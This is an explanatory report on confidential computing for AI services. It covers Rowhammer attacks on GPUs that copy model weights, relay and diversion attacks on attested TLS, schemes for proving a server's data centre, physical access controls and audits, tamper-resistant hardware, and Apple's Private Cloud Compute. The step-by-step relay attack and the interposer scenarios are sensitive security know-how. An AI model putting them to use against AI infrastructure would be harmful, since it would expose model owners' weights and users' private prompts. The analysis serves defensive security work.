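Some GPUs with a confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, don't use HBM. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are soldered to the circuit board around the processor. Like HBM, they don't sit in a slot, but their connections run across the board, where an attacker can reach them more easily than inside a package.

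### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer is a way to change memory without physical access to the hardware. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto flipped a bit in the page tables of an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Their program could then edit its own page tables and reach any part of the GPU's memory. They used that access to copy a language model's weights and take control of the host computer. They had turned off the GPU's error correction for the attack, and found two cloud providers that also left it off by default.

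Error correction on these GPUs can repair one flipped bit in a block of memory and detect two, but three can go undetected. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports an attack that produced enough flips to exploit this. It caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation models, up to 23,500 times as many as the first attack on GPUs. On an A6000 with error correction on, finding suitable bits took four days, and gaining control of memory took less than two minutes. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence.

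Neither attack has worked on a GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists only Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supporting that mode, and the GPUs on which the researchers flipped bits are all older. GPUThor produced no flips on the A30, the only GPU with HBM in its tests, or on several newer models without HBM. These results are encouraging but don't show that an H100 or a B200 is safe. The GPUBreach researchers point out that NVIDIA's security notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell may be affected, and the GPUThor researchers expect the error correction built into newer memory chips to remain vulnerable when several bits flip at once.

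An operator would also have trouble using Rowhammer against a confidential GPU. The attack requires running a program on the GPU, and usually only the customer's CVM can do that. An operator who had already broken into the CVM could read the weights without flipping any bits. The more likely attacker is a user of a service that runs users' own code on the GPU, since the GPU separates programs with page tables, not encryption. Trusted I/O would make such an attack more serious, because a GPU under the user's control might then also reach the CVM's private memory.

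## Proving which machine and data centre a workload runs in

An attestation report identifies the software and the processor, but not who runs the server or which building it is in. A report from a server in a rented garage can pass the same checks as one from a large provider's data centre. This matters because anyone with physical access to the server can attack its memory bus cheaply.

A company that rents a CVM usually knows from its contract where the CVM runs, but the company's users don't. Rezabek and colleagues give the examples of a genomics firm, an AI inference provider and an online bank, whose customers cannot cryptographically confirm which cloud hosts the service. A user can also verify a genuine machine and then unknowingly send data to a different one.

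### Relaying a genuine report

Suppose a user wants to send a private prompt to an AI service that runs in a CVM. An attacker has redirected the user's connection to an unprotected computer and can also reach the real CVM over the network.

1. The user's software (the client) connects to the attacker's computer and sends a new random number, which the attestation report must contain.
2. The attacker opens a second connection, to the genuine CVM, and passes the number on.
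3. The CVM returns a report with the approved measurement and the random number.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the client, which checks the signature, the measurement and the number. All are correct.
5. The client sends the prompt over its encrypted connection, which ends at the attacker's computer.

This is a relay attack, in which the attacker forges nothing. The TEE.fail researchers likewise used a genuine report from a GPU in another machine.

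The procedure for releasing a model's weight key stops this simple version, because its report also contains the CVM's public key and the attacker lacks the matching private key. That protection lasts only as long as the private key stays inside the CVM. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, point out that a flaw in the code can leak the private key, or someone outside the CVM may have supplied it and kept a copy. An attacker who has the private key can use it to answer the client while the genuine CVM keeps producing fresh reports for the matching public key.

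A diversion attack sends a client to a different server from the one it asked for. Web browsers guard against this by checking a certificate that ties the server to a domain name. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed standard called TLS-a send attestation evidence in place of that certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. The measurement in that evidence doesn't cover the server's hostname, so an attacker can divert the client to another data centre, according to Usama and Peg (2026). The server there could run the same approved software with an interposer on its memory bus.

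### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity. "Attested TLS" adds an attestation report, which many designs send during the handshake. These designs include a value in the report that is supposed to tie it to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet examined seven such values with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

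| Value in the report | Software listed as using it in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS greeting | Meta's AI |
| Separate random number for attestation | None |
| "Early exporter", a value derived from the client's greeting | None |
| Server's public key | None |
| Attestation number and early exporter | None |
| Attestation number and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group |
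| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | None |

None of the seven stopped relay attacks. An attacker can forward the random numbers and the client's hello message to the genuine confidential virtual machine (CVM), and a leaked private key defeats the check on the public key. Combining the values doesn't help, because the attacker can satisfy the check on each one separately.

In a relay, the client connects to the attacker and the attacker connects to the CVM, and each connection has its own secret keys. The CVM could expose the attacker by including in its report a value derived from the keys of its own connection. The client would find that this value doesn't match its own keys. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a draft submitted to the standards body responsible for TLS, observes that one proposed design fails because it lacks such a shared secret.

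The designers' choice of keys also matters, because TLS produces keys in stages. Sardar and colleagues define three levels of binding. Level 1 uses the first secret the two sides agree on, level 2 uses the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and level 3 uses the keys that later encrypt the client's data. At the first two levels the server has not yet proved its identity, so the report may be tied to an impostor. Sardar and colleagues say a report sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at most, and they favour sending it afterwards. This would also let a client request a new report during a long connection without reconnecting.

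*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another remedy, TLSLatch. It ties the attestation report to the current connection and separately checks the service's ordinary TLS identity, and the client requires both checks to pass. Companies could add it without changing their applications or certificates.

### The affected products

The researchers' findings led to a vulnerability record for Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data inside CVMs. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel processors. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 but rates the attack as highly complex, because the attacker must first extract the CVM's private TLS key. A cloud provider could do this more easily than an outsider, since it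 could use an interposer, as in TEE.fail.

Cocos AI accepted the finding, rated it slightly higher, at 7.8, and credited the researchers. According to VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos*, no patch or complete workaround existed when the record appeared in March 2026. The company later redesigned its protocol. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, say the new version achieves level 2 binding and "formally" mitigates the flaw. The redesign should stop the relay described above, because the attacker's two connections have different handshake keys. Sardar and colleagues still maintain that level 2 is not enough, because the keys that protect the client's data come later.

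Edgeless Systems also has a security advisory, credited to Sardar. Sardar (2026) notes that Meta's design was vulnerable even though the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed it. By September 2026, the updated draft of *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* listed Meta under the combination of attestation number and public key, which suggests that Meta had changed its protocol. That combination is harder to attack than the TLS random number alone, but it failed in Cocos AI.

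Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines claiming that confidential computing's trust mechanism is broken. Anjuna sells a competing product, but it is correct on its main point that the flaw is in how these protocols use attestation, not in the hardware or attestation itself. Better protocols can fix the flaw, but even a perfect one would only assure the client that its connection ends in the CVM that produced the report, wherever that CVM is.

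### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to prove the location as well. Several of them work at Flashbots, which develops Ethereum software and runs services in TEEs. DCEA adds a second root of trust, a source of signatures that the customer accepts without further proof. Intel vouches for the processor, as before, and the cloud provider vouches for the server through its Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

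A TPM is a security chip that records hashes of the software a computer loads as it starts. It stores the hashes in registers and can sign the registers' contents. Software can add to a register but can't set it to a chosen value. Under DCEA, the provider issues a certificate for each TPM in its data centres, so a valid signature indicates that the chip is in one of the provider's servers.

A certified TPM signature is not enough by itself, because an attacker could run a CVM at home and relay its TPM requests to a rented server in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack. To prevent it, DCEA ties the two sources of evidence together. The strictest version is for a customer, or an untrusted service operator, who rents a whole server and installs its hypervisor:

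1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor and the program that provides CVMs with virtual TPMs. It records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key. The physical TPM allows the use of this key only while its registers match the approved software, and signs a hash of the public half.
3. The CVM puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX attestation report.
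4. The verifier sends a new random number and receives a TDX report and a signed statement from the virtual TPM. It checks Intel's certificates, the provider's certificates, the random number and the hash of the key.
5. The verifier compares the boot measurements from both sources.

The comparison is possible because TDX and the virtual TPM each record the startup of the same CVM:

| What started | Virtual TPM registers | TDX report |
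|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | 0 | Initial measurement |
| Firmware data and settings | 1 and 7 | Runtime register 0 |
| Operating system kernel and boot parameters | 2–5 | Runtime register 1 |
| Applications | 8–15 | Runtime register 2 |

Comparing the measurements in the two records can expose a careless relay, but a match doesn't prove that both records came from one machine, because two servers with identical software produce identical measurements. The certificate identifies the server, and the restricted signing key is supposed to keep an attacker from using that server's trusted platform module (TPM) on behalf of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) adds that limits on response time can reveal a long relay.

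In the more common arrangement, the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The verifier makes the same comparison but has to trust the provider to run the virtual TPM honestly. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker.

### Cost and assumptions of the prototype

Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud, the only provider in their survey that supported both arrangements with TDX. They repeated each operation 500 times. A signed statement took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. A TDX report took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud but 1.1 seconds on their own server. The comparison took about 0.2 seconds. They put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds, which matches the faster figures, but the slower ones add up to nearly two seconds. Either delay is tolerable if the client checks once at the start of a session.

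DCEA does not yet work on AMD's chips, because SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the runtime registers. On Microsoft Azure, an extra layer of software between the hypervisor and the CVM prevents the two sets of measurements from matching.

The researchers also give a formal proof that, if a verifier accepts the evidence, the CVM and the TPM are in the same machine. The proof allows the attacker to control all the software on the host but assumes the following about the hardware:

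- Nobody can forge Intel's or the TPM's signatures.
- Nobody compromised the server before it reached the data centre.
- Nobody tampers with it there.
- The provider certifies only TPMs in its own facilities.

Stolen attestation keys undermine the first assumption, although a thief with an Intel key would still need a matching statement from one of the provider's TPMs. The third assumption excludes the attacks that made location important, so DCEA can show that a server belongs to a particular provider but cannot rule out that the provider has tampered with it.

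### Registries of machines

Simpler schemes look up the identity of the processor. Every TDX report comes with a certificate containing a unique identifier for the machine, and a provider can publish a list of the identifiers it owns. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a registry that gives the zone where each host is located and when Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine number into the report, so that nobody can substitute a report from another customer's CVM. Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its own verification software, so users of its services can tell whether a report comes from a Google machine.

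Google's registry covers only Google, but Intel proposes a format that any owner can use. Intel had already suggested in its October 2025 notice on interposer attacks that owners could show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a machine with a certain identifier belongs to a named owner. The owner or someone acting for it, rather than Intel, signs the statement. Bronk and colleagues say that the endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

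These endorsements can become outdated. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data centre operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building and keep using its valid identity elsewhere. Intel's format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods. They also recommend resetting the machine when its owner changes, which gives it a new identifier, but a dishonest operator would skip the reset.

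The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that use TEEs, keeps a registry that doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, each entry links a hardware identifier to a particular machine and location, and several independent members must approve it. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes verification that uses random challenges and cross-checked results. Its December 2025 announcement said a sixth machine would follow within weeks, so the registry was tiny compared with a cloud provider's fleet. Requiring several approvals makes a false entry harder to create, but members can't watch the machine afterwards.

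A report signed with a key stolen from a listed machine would still pass any of these checks.

### Accepting fewer machines

A customer can limit the damage from stolen keys by keeping an allow-list of the individual machines to which it will release its secrets. If the customer has no such list, an attacker can get the weights with a key stolen from any genuine machine that has suitable firmware.

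The following figures are illustrative. Suppose each machine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its attestation key in a year, and that losses are independent. If a customer accepts N machines, the chance that at least one key is lost is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

| Machines accepted | Chance that at least one loses its key in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

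Reducing the number of machines from 100,000 to 50 makes the risk more than 1,200 times smaller, without any improvement to the machines themselves.

The real advantage of an allow-list is probably larger, because an attacker can buy an up-to-date Intel server in order to extract its key. A customer who accepts every up-to-date Intel server would accept that one too, whereas an allow-list excludes it. But keys are not always lost independently. BadFuse works on AMD's Milan chips as a class, so a malicious administrator who runs 50 Milan machines could extract all of their keys.

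Allow-lists are easiest to maintain for dedicated servers. In a shared cloud, the provider may start a CVM on any of thousands of hosts and regularly replaces old ones, so a short list reduces the customer's choice of machines and can delay a restart. Some AMD servers sign reports with a key that belongs to the provider and doesn't identify the chip, so a customer can't list individual chips. An allow-list also doesn't protect against an attack on a listed machine.

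### Whether reputation deters the provider

The location checks all depend on the provider not attacking its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues call this economically rational, arguing that a physical attack would lose the provider reputation and future revenue worth "far more than any benefit it might gain".

This assumption is reasonable for a large cloud provider and an ordinary customer. The provider has many other customers who might leave, and one customer's data is seldom worth that risk. The assumption is much weaker for an anonymous operator on a blockchain network, who can start again under another name. Knowing that a server belongs to an established provider is therefore useful.

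But reputation deters an attack only to the extent that people might find out about it. A provider that cares only about money would be deterred if

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > gain from the attack

Suppose exposure would cost a provider $10 billion. With a 50% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $5 billion, but with a 1% chance it is only $100 million, which may be less than a leading model's weights are worth to a competitor. Passive interposers and forged reports are hard to detect, so the chance of exposure could be low unless an employee talks. Some cloud providers also develop their own AI models and would gain more than most from a rival's weights.

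The argument also relies on the provider being a single decision-maker, but a technician who takes a bribe doesn't bear the company's losses. A government order to cooperate in secret also changes the provider's incentives, since refusing may harm the company more than the small risk of exposure.

Like SEV-SNP, DCEA assumes that the provider's hypervisor may be hostile but that the provider will not physically tamper with the server. If concern for its reputation would stop a provider from installing an interposer, it should also stop the provider from running a malicious hypervisor. DCEA is therefore useful mainly against intruders and rogue administrators.

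Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that they include the provider's data centre in the trusted computing base (TCB), although customers adopt confidential computing largely to take the provider out of it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach reply that customers were already trusting the operator without saying so, and that a signed proof makes the operator "an accountable participant". Customers can then choose the operator, refuse unknown ones and hold a named company to a contract, but they have to accept the operator's signature as evidence about its own building.

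## Physical access to servers and how it is controlled

Somebody has to open a server to fit an interposer, and many people have the opportunity between its manufacture and its recycling. Large cloud providers use guards, metal detectors, cameras and locked racks to stop intruders and dishonest employees. The provider runs these controls, so they do little to protect a customer from the provider itself. Outside auditors test the controls, but they can't tell a customer whether a particular server is free of tampering. Some small key-storage devices can erase their keys when someone breaks into them, but GPU racks are much harder to seal.

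### Who can touch a server

De Meulemeester and colleagues say a DDRop interposer could get into a server through data-centre insiders, tampering with equipment in transit or during setup, or legal compulsion. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also considered attacks on memory modules in the factory. Disposal gives attackers another opportunity, because a retired processor still contains its attestation secret.

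| When | Who can touch the server | What published attacks would let them do | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and shipping | Chip and memory makers, assemblers, freight firms | Extract an attestation key, or hide an interposer for later | Custody records and inspection on arrival |
| Installation | The provider's staff and contractors | Fit an interposer before the first customer arrives | Inventory checks and supervision |
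| Operation and repair | Technicians, visiting engineers, staff of a colocation firm (a company that rents out data-centre space) | Fit an interposer during a repair | Cameras, short visits and a lack of administrator rights |
| Under a legal order | Officials, or staff acting for them | Any of the attacks, with the provider's help | The limits of the order |
| Disposal | Recyclers, resellers and buyers | Extract an attestation key | Revocation and allow-lists |

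A technician could install DDRop's interposer during a repair visit, because it takes only minutes. But the attacker must also control the hypervisor and the startup firmware, so a technician without that control would need an accomplice among the administrators. So would a freight worker who hid the device in a shipment.

The TEE.fail attack uses bulky equipment that other staff might notice in a working rack, so it suits someone who has the server to themselves, such as a person who intercepts a delivery. The interceptor needs no accomplice, because anyone who holds a server can install their own software on it. They could extract the attestation key, repack the server and send it on.

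The buyer of a retired server could do the same. Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025) reports that in 2024 the company met its target of reusing or recycling 90% of its decommissioned cloud hardware. Providers remove customers' data first. Google wipes encrypted drives in several steps with two independent checks, and shreds any that fail. But these rules are for storage devices, and wiping or shredding a drive does not erase the secret in the processor's fuses. Customers are safer from a resold processor if they accept only listed machines and the provider promptly removes retired ones from the list.

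### Incidents on the public record

Few confirmed cases of tampering with servers are public. One of the best known comes from a 2010 internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014). The newsletter describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets, fitted them with surveillance devices and sent them on.

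In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage business $35 million over its disposal of old equipment. The company had hired a moving firm with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. Neither case involved confidential computing, but they show that an attacker could get access to a server's hardware before it is installed or after it is retired.

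Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the report, and it remains unconfirmed.

Outsiders are unlikely to learn about incidents inside a provider's server halls. Microsoft says its security staff write a report on each event, investigate the cause and use the findings to improve procedures, but it does not promise to share the reports with customers. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried to misuse physical access.

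### Controls inside the data centre

A technician at a Microsoft data centre needs time-limited approval to enter for a specific business purpose. The site has a perimeter fence, guards at the entrance, and two-factor authentication with biometrics inside the building. Everyone entering or leaving the server floor goes through full-body metal detection, and only approved devices may come in. Cameras film the front and back of every rack, and Microsoft keeps the recordings for at least 90 days. Visitors stay with an escort throughout.

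AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has similar rules. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a server floor. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, people may enter only the parts of the building they need, and an alarm sounds if someone forces a server-room door or holds it open. Separate AWS teams run the systems that grant access and those that monitor it, which makes it harder for one person to approve an entry and then hide it.

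Google keeps some of its servers in other companies' data centres, where it must also guard against the building's staff. It installs its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors there, independent of the building operator's.

Providers also track parts. Microsoft requires suppliers to follow chain-of-custody procedures, which document who has held an item and when. Staff check each delivery against a ticket, scan it and tag it. Microsoft says it also inspects equipment to confirm that nobody has altered the firmware or components.

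Together, these controls would make it hard to bring TEE.fail's equipment onto a server floor. A DDRop board is much smaller, and a technician sent to replace faulty memory has a good reason to carry parts and open the server. Cameras would record the repair but might not show what went into the memory slot. Inventory checks might also miss the board, because the original memory module is still there, plugged into it. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention the possibility of modified memory modules, which might leave no extra board for an inspector to find.

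Having a second person watch every repair would help, but the two-person rules that providers describe publicly mostly cover other work. Microsoft has two employees supervise storage media when it leaves the secured area. AWS requires several people to approve sensitive administrative operations, and Google has a similar rule for its engineers. None of these rules requires a second person to be present when a technician opens a server.

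### Locked racks that raise an alarm

Google also keeps some of its machines in locked rack enclosures. Sensors detect when someone opens the rack door or a server's case, and Google may treat the two signals together as a high-risk event. Software can then stop sensitive services on the affected machines, wipe their data and disconnect the rack from the network. Google says an attacker who reaches a machine therefore "can't extract any data".

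This is a good defence against someone who breaks into a rack to steal data from a running server. But an attacker fitting an interposer normally has to switch the server off first, so no customer's data is in memory at that point. The danger begins when the server returns to service and a new CVM starts on it. To stop the attack, the provider has to inspect the inside of the server before letting customers back on.

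The alarms also have to allow for legitimate repairs, such as replacing a fan, so a technician who tampers with a server under a genuine repair order is harder to catch than an intruder. And because Google operates the sensors and decides how to respond to them, they can't protect a customer from Google itself.

### What auditors can and cannot show

Cloud customers rarely get to inspect these controls. AWS keeps the locations of its data centres confidential and refers customers to its SOC 2 report. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against published criteria for security and related matters. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a "Type 2" report covers how they worked over several months. Companies can also get a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, if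 an outside auditor finds that they assess their risks, choose suitable controls and keep those controls under review.

AWS's *Data Layer* says that outside auditors check the company against more than 2,600 requirements throughout the year. Depending on the audit, they may interview staff about how they dispose of storage media, watch security camera feeds, and test the devices that control doors. These checks can reveal a badge that still works after its owner has left, or a camera that isn't recording. AWS's examples do not include opening servers to look for added circuit boards.

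Opening a few servers would not help much anyway. If auditors pick n servers at random from a total of N, and k of them contain an interposer, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

If a data centre has 10,000 servers and five have interposers, auditors who open 50 servers have about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to open about 4,500. An attacker interested in one customer might need only a single interposer, which would be even harder to find.

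Audit reports also cover only particular places and dates. Microsoft's *Azure and Azure Government SOC 3 Report* (2020) covers the security and availability of listed data centres from April 2017 to March 2018. A SOC 3 report is the shorter version that companies can publish. A customer reading such a report has to assume that the controls still work.

ISO 27001 assessments can be even further removed from the server. Read (2025), in *Assessment Report*, assessed Microsoft against that standard and four related ones over five days in February 2025. The report gives the location as Redmond, Microsoft's headquarters. A headquarters is a sensible place to examine how a company manages security, but the result provides little evidence about any individual machine.

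Both kinds of audit work best when the company's managers want the controls to succeed. Auditors rely heavily on the company's own records and staff, so they would struggle to find an interposer that senior managers had agreed to conceal. Attestation does not fill this gap because, as Rezabek and colleagues point out, a report from the processor contains no evidence that its surroundings prevent physical attacks.

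### Hardware that erases its own secrets

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them for its owner. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic products, sets four levels of security, each with more physical protection than the one below.

| Level | Physical protection for a device such as an HSM |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-grade components, with no special defence against tampering |
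| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors all around the device that detect a break-in from any direction and trigger the erasure, plus protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures |

Many cloud customers already use such devices. Google, for example, lets customers keep keys in hardware certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard.

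Manufacturers can seal a hardware security module (HSM) because it produces little heat and nobody needs to repair its insides. Some designs wrap the circuits in a mesh of fine wires and include a battery that keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Cutting a wire makes the device erase its keys. If an HSM fails, the owner replaces it and restores the keys from a backup.

A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs uses more than 100 kilowatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. Any enclosure would need openings for coolant pipes, power lines and network cables. GPU servers also break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours, and attributed most to hardware faults.

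If opening the rack erased the secrets, a CVM could fetch the weight key and load the weights again. Securing the rack after each repair is harder, because somebody has to close it and confirm that nothing has been added. That person usually works for the operator, so the customer still has to trust the operator's staff.

An HSM alone doesn't solve the problem either. It can protect the weight key until a CVM passes attestation, but the CVM then needs the key in the server's main memory, where an attacker can use an interposer to target the key.

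Even hardware designed to detect tampering can react too slowly. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure. The attacker lowers the supply voltage so quickly that the chip stops working before it can erase its data, but leaves enough voltage for the memory to keep its contents. The attacker then has unlimited time to extract them.

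### AMD's tamper-resistant chips

In November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, a line of chips that resist some physical attacks. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reprints the press release, AMD covers the whole back of the main chip with a second piece of silicon containing sensors. This sensor layer detects attacks from that side and prevents the chip from starting if someone has damaged or removed the layer. The chips also have improved detectors for glitch attacks, which briefly disturb the power supply to make a chip malfunction.

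Attackers can observe or disturb a chip's circuits through the silicon on its back. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) describes how a researcher read decrypted data from an older FPGA this way, without touching the circuits. AMD considered the attack outside that chip's threat model and suggested enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering. These attacks need expensive equipment. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory equipment for a laser attack on a small Raspberry Pi chip at about $250,000. The attacker also had to damage the chip's packaging to reach the silicon.

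AMD's new protection comes in three Versal TR models, which combine modest processors with reconfigurable circuits and are not meant for AI servers. The announcement includes no EPYC server processors or data-centre GPUs. The intended customers are defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology companies, according to *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026). AMD expects to start production in the first half of 2028.

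A shield on the back of a processor would not detect an interposer in a memory slot. AMD is therefore adding protection against costly laboratory attacks to one specialised product line, while its server processors remain vulnerable to an attack that uses a $159 device.

### Whether data centres provide the missing protection

Chip vendors exclude most physical attacks from their threat models, arguing that whoever runs the building has to prevent them. Sakurai supports part of this argument, writing that interposer attacks require access to the machine, so guarded data centres resist them better. This is true of attacks by outsiders and by most employees acting alone, who seldom have both physical access and administrator rights.

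An administrator and a technician working together are a more serious threat. Asad and colleagues say SEV-SNP's threat model does not require trust in hypervisor administrators, or in technicians who have access only to switched-off hardware. But DDRop can also interfere with CVMs on AMD's chips. A technician could fit the interposer while the server is off, and an administrator could use it after the server restarts. The distinction between running and switched-off hardware therefore protects customers less than it appears to.

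If the provider is the attacker, the building's security gives the customer no protection. The provider employs the guards, approves the visits and keeps the recordings. Its managers could authorise the attack as routine maintenance, whether they wanted the data themselves or were complying with a secret legal order.

### Whether the products promise protection from the owner

Sales material supports the researchers' complaint that companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider. In *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026), AMD tells government buyers that SEV keeps workloads private "even from the underlying infrastructure". A buyer could reasonably take this to mean that workloads are also private from the people who own the infrastructure.

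AWS makes a similarly broad claim about its Nitro System and several other services, saying they give its operators no "technical means" of accessing customer data and that the design protects against "even coerced disclosure". Yet on the same page, AWS says only that its data centres "reduce the risk" of physical attacks. The first claim is about administrators' tools and doesn't establish what AWS could do by tampering with its own hardware.

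NVIDIA more cautiously says that people with privileged access to the data centre should not be able to see model weights "through normal platform control". That wording does not cover physical tampering.

The gap between the promise and the exclusion can confuse specialists as well as buyers. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, claims to withstand an attacker who controls all the host's software and can probe the memory. It excludes side channels. That exclusion might cover TEE.fail, but it would not cover DDRop, which interferes with writes. A design built on today's server TEEs can't protect memory from tampering any better than the chips do, unless it adds a defence of its own.

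The researchers' criticism of the sales language is right. A large AI company's security team should have read the exclusion in AMD's technical paper, but a hospital or government department that relies on a brochure may not have. The fairest short description is that confidential computing aims to keep out the provider's software and administrators, but not a provider willing to tamper with its own servers.

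Vendors sometimes fix physical attacks that they consider outside their threat model. AMD did so for the physical route to its security processor but not for TEE.fail, probably because new firmware could fix the first problem, while the second requires different memory encryption. Customers therefore can't tell from the threat model alone which physical attacks a vendor will try to prevent.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests two ways to resolve the dispute. Providers could extend attestation to include evidence that a machine is in a trusted data centre, as DCEA does. Chip makers could instead broaden their threat model to cover physical attacks and supply-chain tampering, which the paper describes as more demanding. The first option still requires customers to trust the provider, and only the second would protect them from the data centre's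 owner.

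## How private AI services divide trust

Nobody can yet buy an AI server that resists tampering by the data centre's owner, so some companies have tried to make tampering less useful. Apple has gone furthest with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Phones send encrypted requests only to servers running software that Apple has recorded in a public log. The service's operators cannot choose which server receives a particular person's request, so an attacker who breaks into one server should get only a small, random share of requests.

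In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where users depend on Google, Intel and NVIDIA as well as Apple. Anthropic has described a design that protects a model's weights as well as prompts, but presented it as early research. AWS is part of the trusted computing base (TCB) of its Nitro servers and asks customers to rely on its internal restrictions.

### How a request reaches an Apple server

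Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. It designs the processors, writes the software and runs the service, so users need protection from Apple itself. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a phone sends a request in roughly these steps:

1. The phone gets a single-use credential showing that it may use the service. Apple signs the credential without seeing its contents, so it can't later match the credential to a person.
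2. The phone contacts the service through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers the phone a small group of them. It knows which model the request needs but not who is asking.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested software with the public log of Apple's releases.
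5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed these checks can decrypt it.
6. A server computes the answer, returns it and deletes the request.

Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. It would have to log any altered server software before using it to read prompts, and outsiders could later examine that version. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are out. A harmful release could therefore run for up to three months before researchers saw it. Users also depend on the iPhone's software, which Apple also writes, to carry out step 4.

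Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to inspect a running server. Nobody can log in remotely, and a server can send out only the kinds of logs and performance figures that Apple approved in advance. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac to look for weaknesses. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid $150,000 to one of them, who found a flaw in the software that sets up each server.

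### What one compromised server yields

AMD and Intel exclude most physical attacks from their threat models. Apple's threat model includes a skilled attacker who has physical access to a server and might extract data while the server is processing it. Apple tries to make such attacks rare by inspecting the hardware, and tries to limit how much data each one exposes.

The inspection starts at the factory, where Apple inventories each server's components, takes high-resolution images of them, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple does not issue the certificate that phones check for in step 4 until this comparison is complete. A freight worker who had fitted an interposer would have to get it past these checks.

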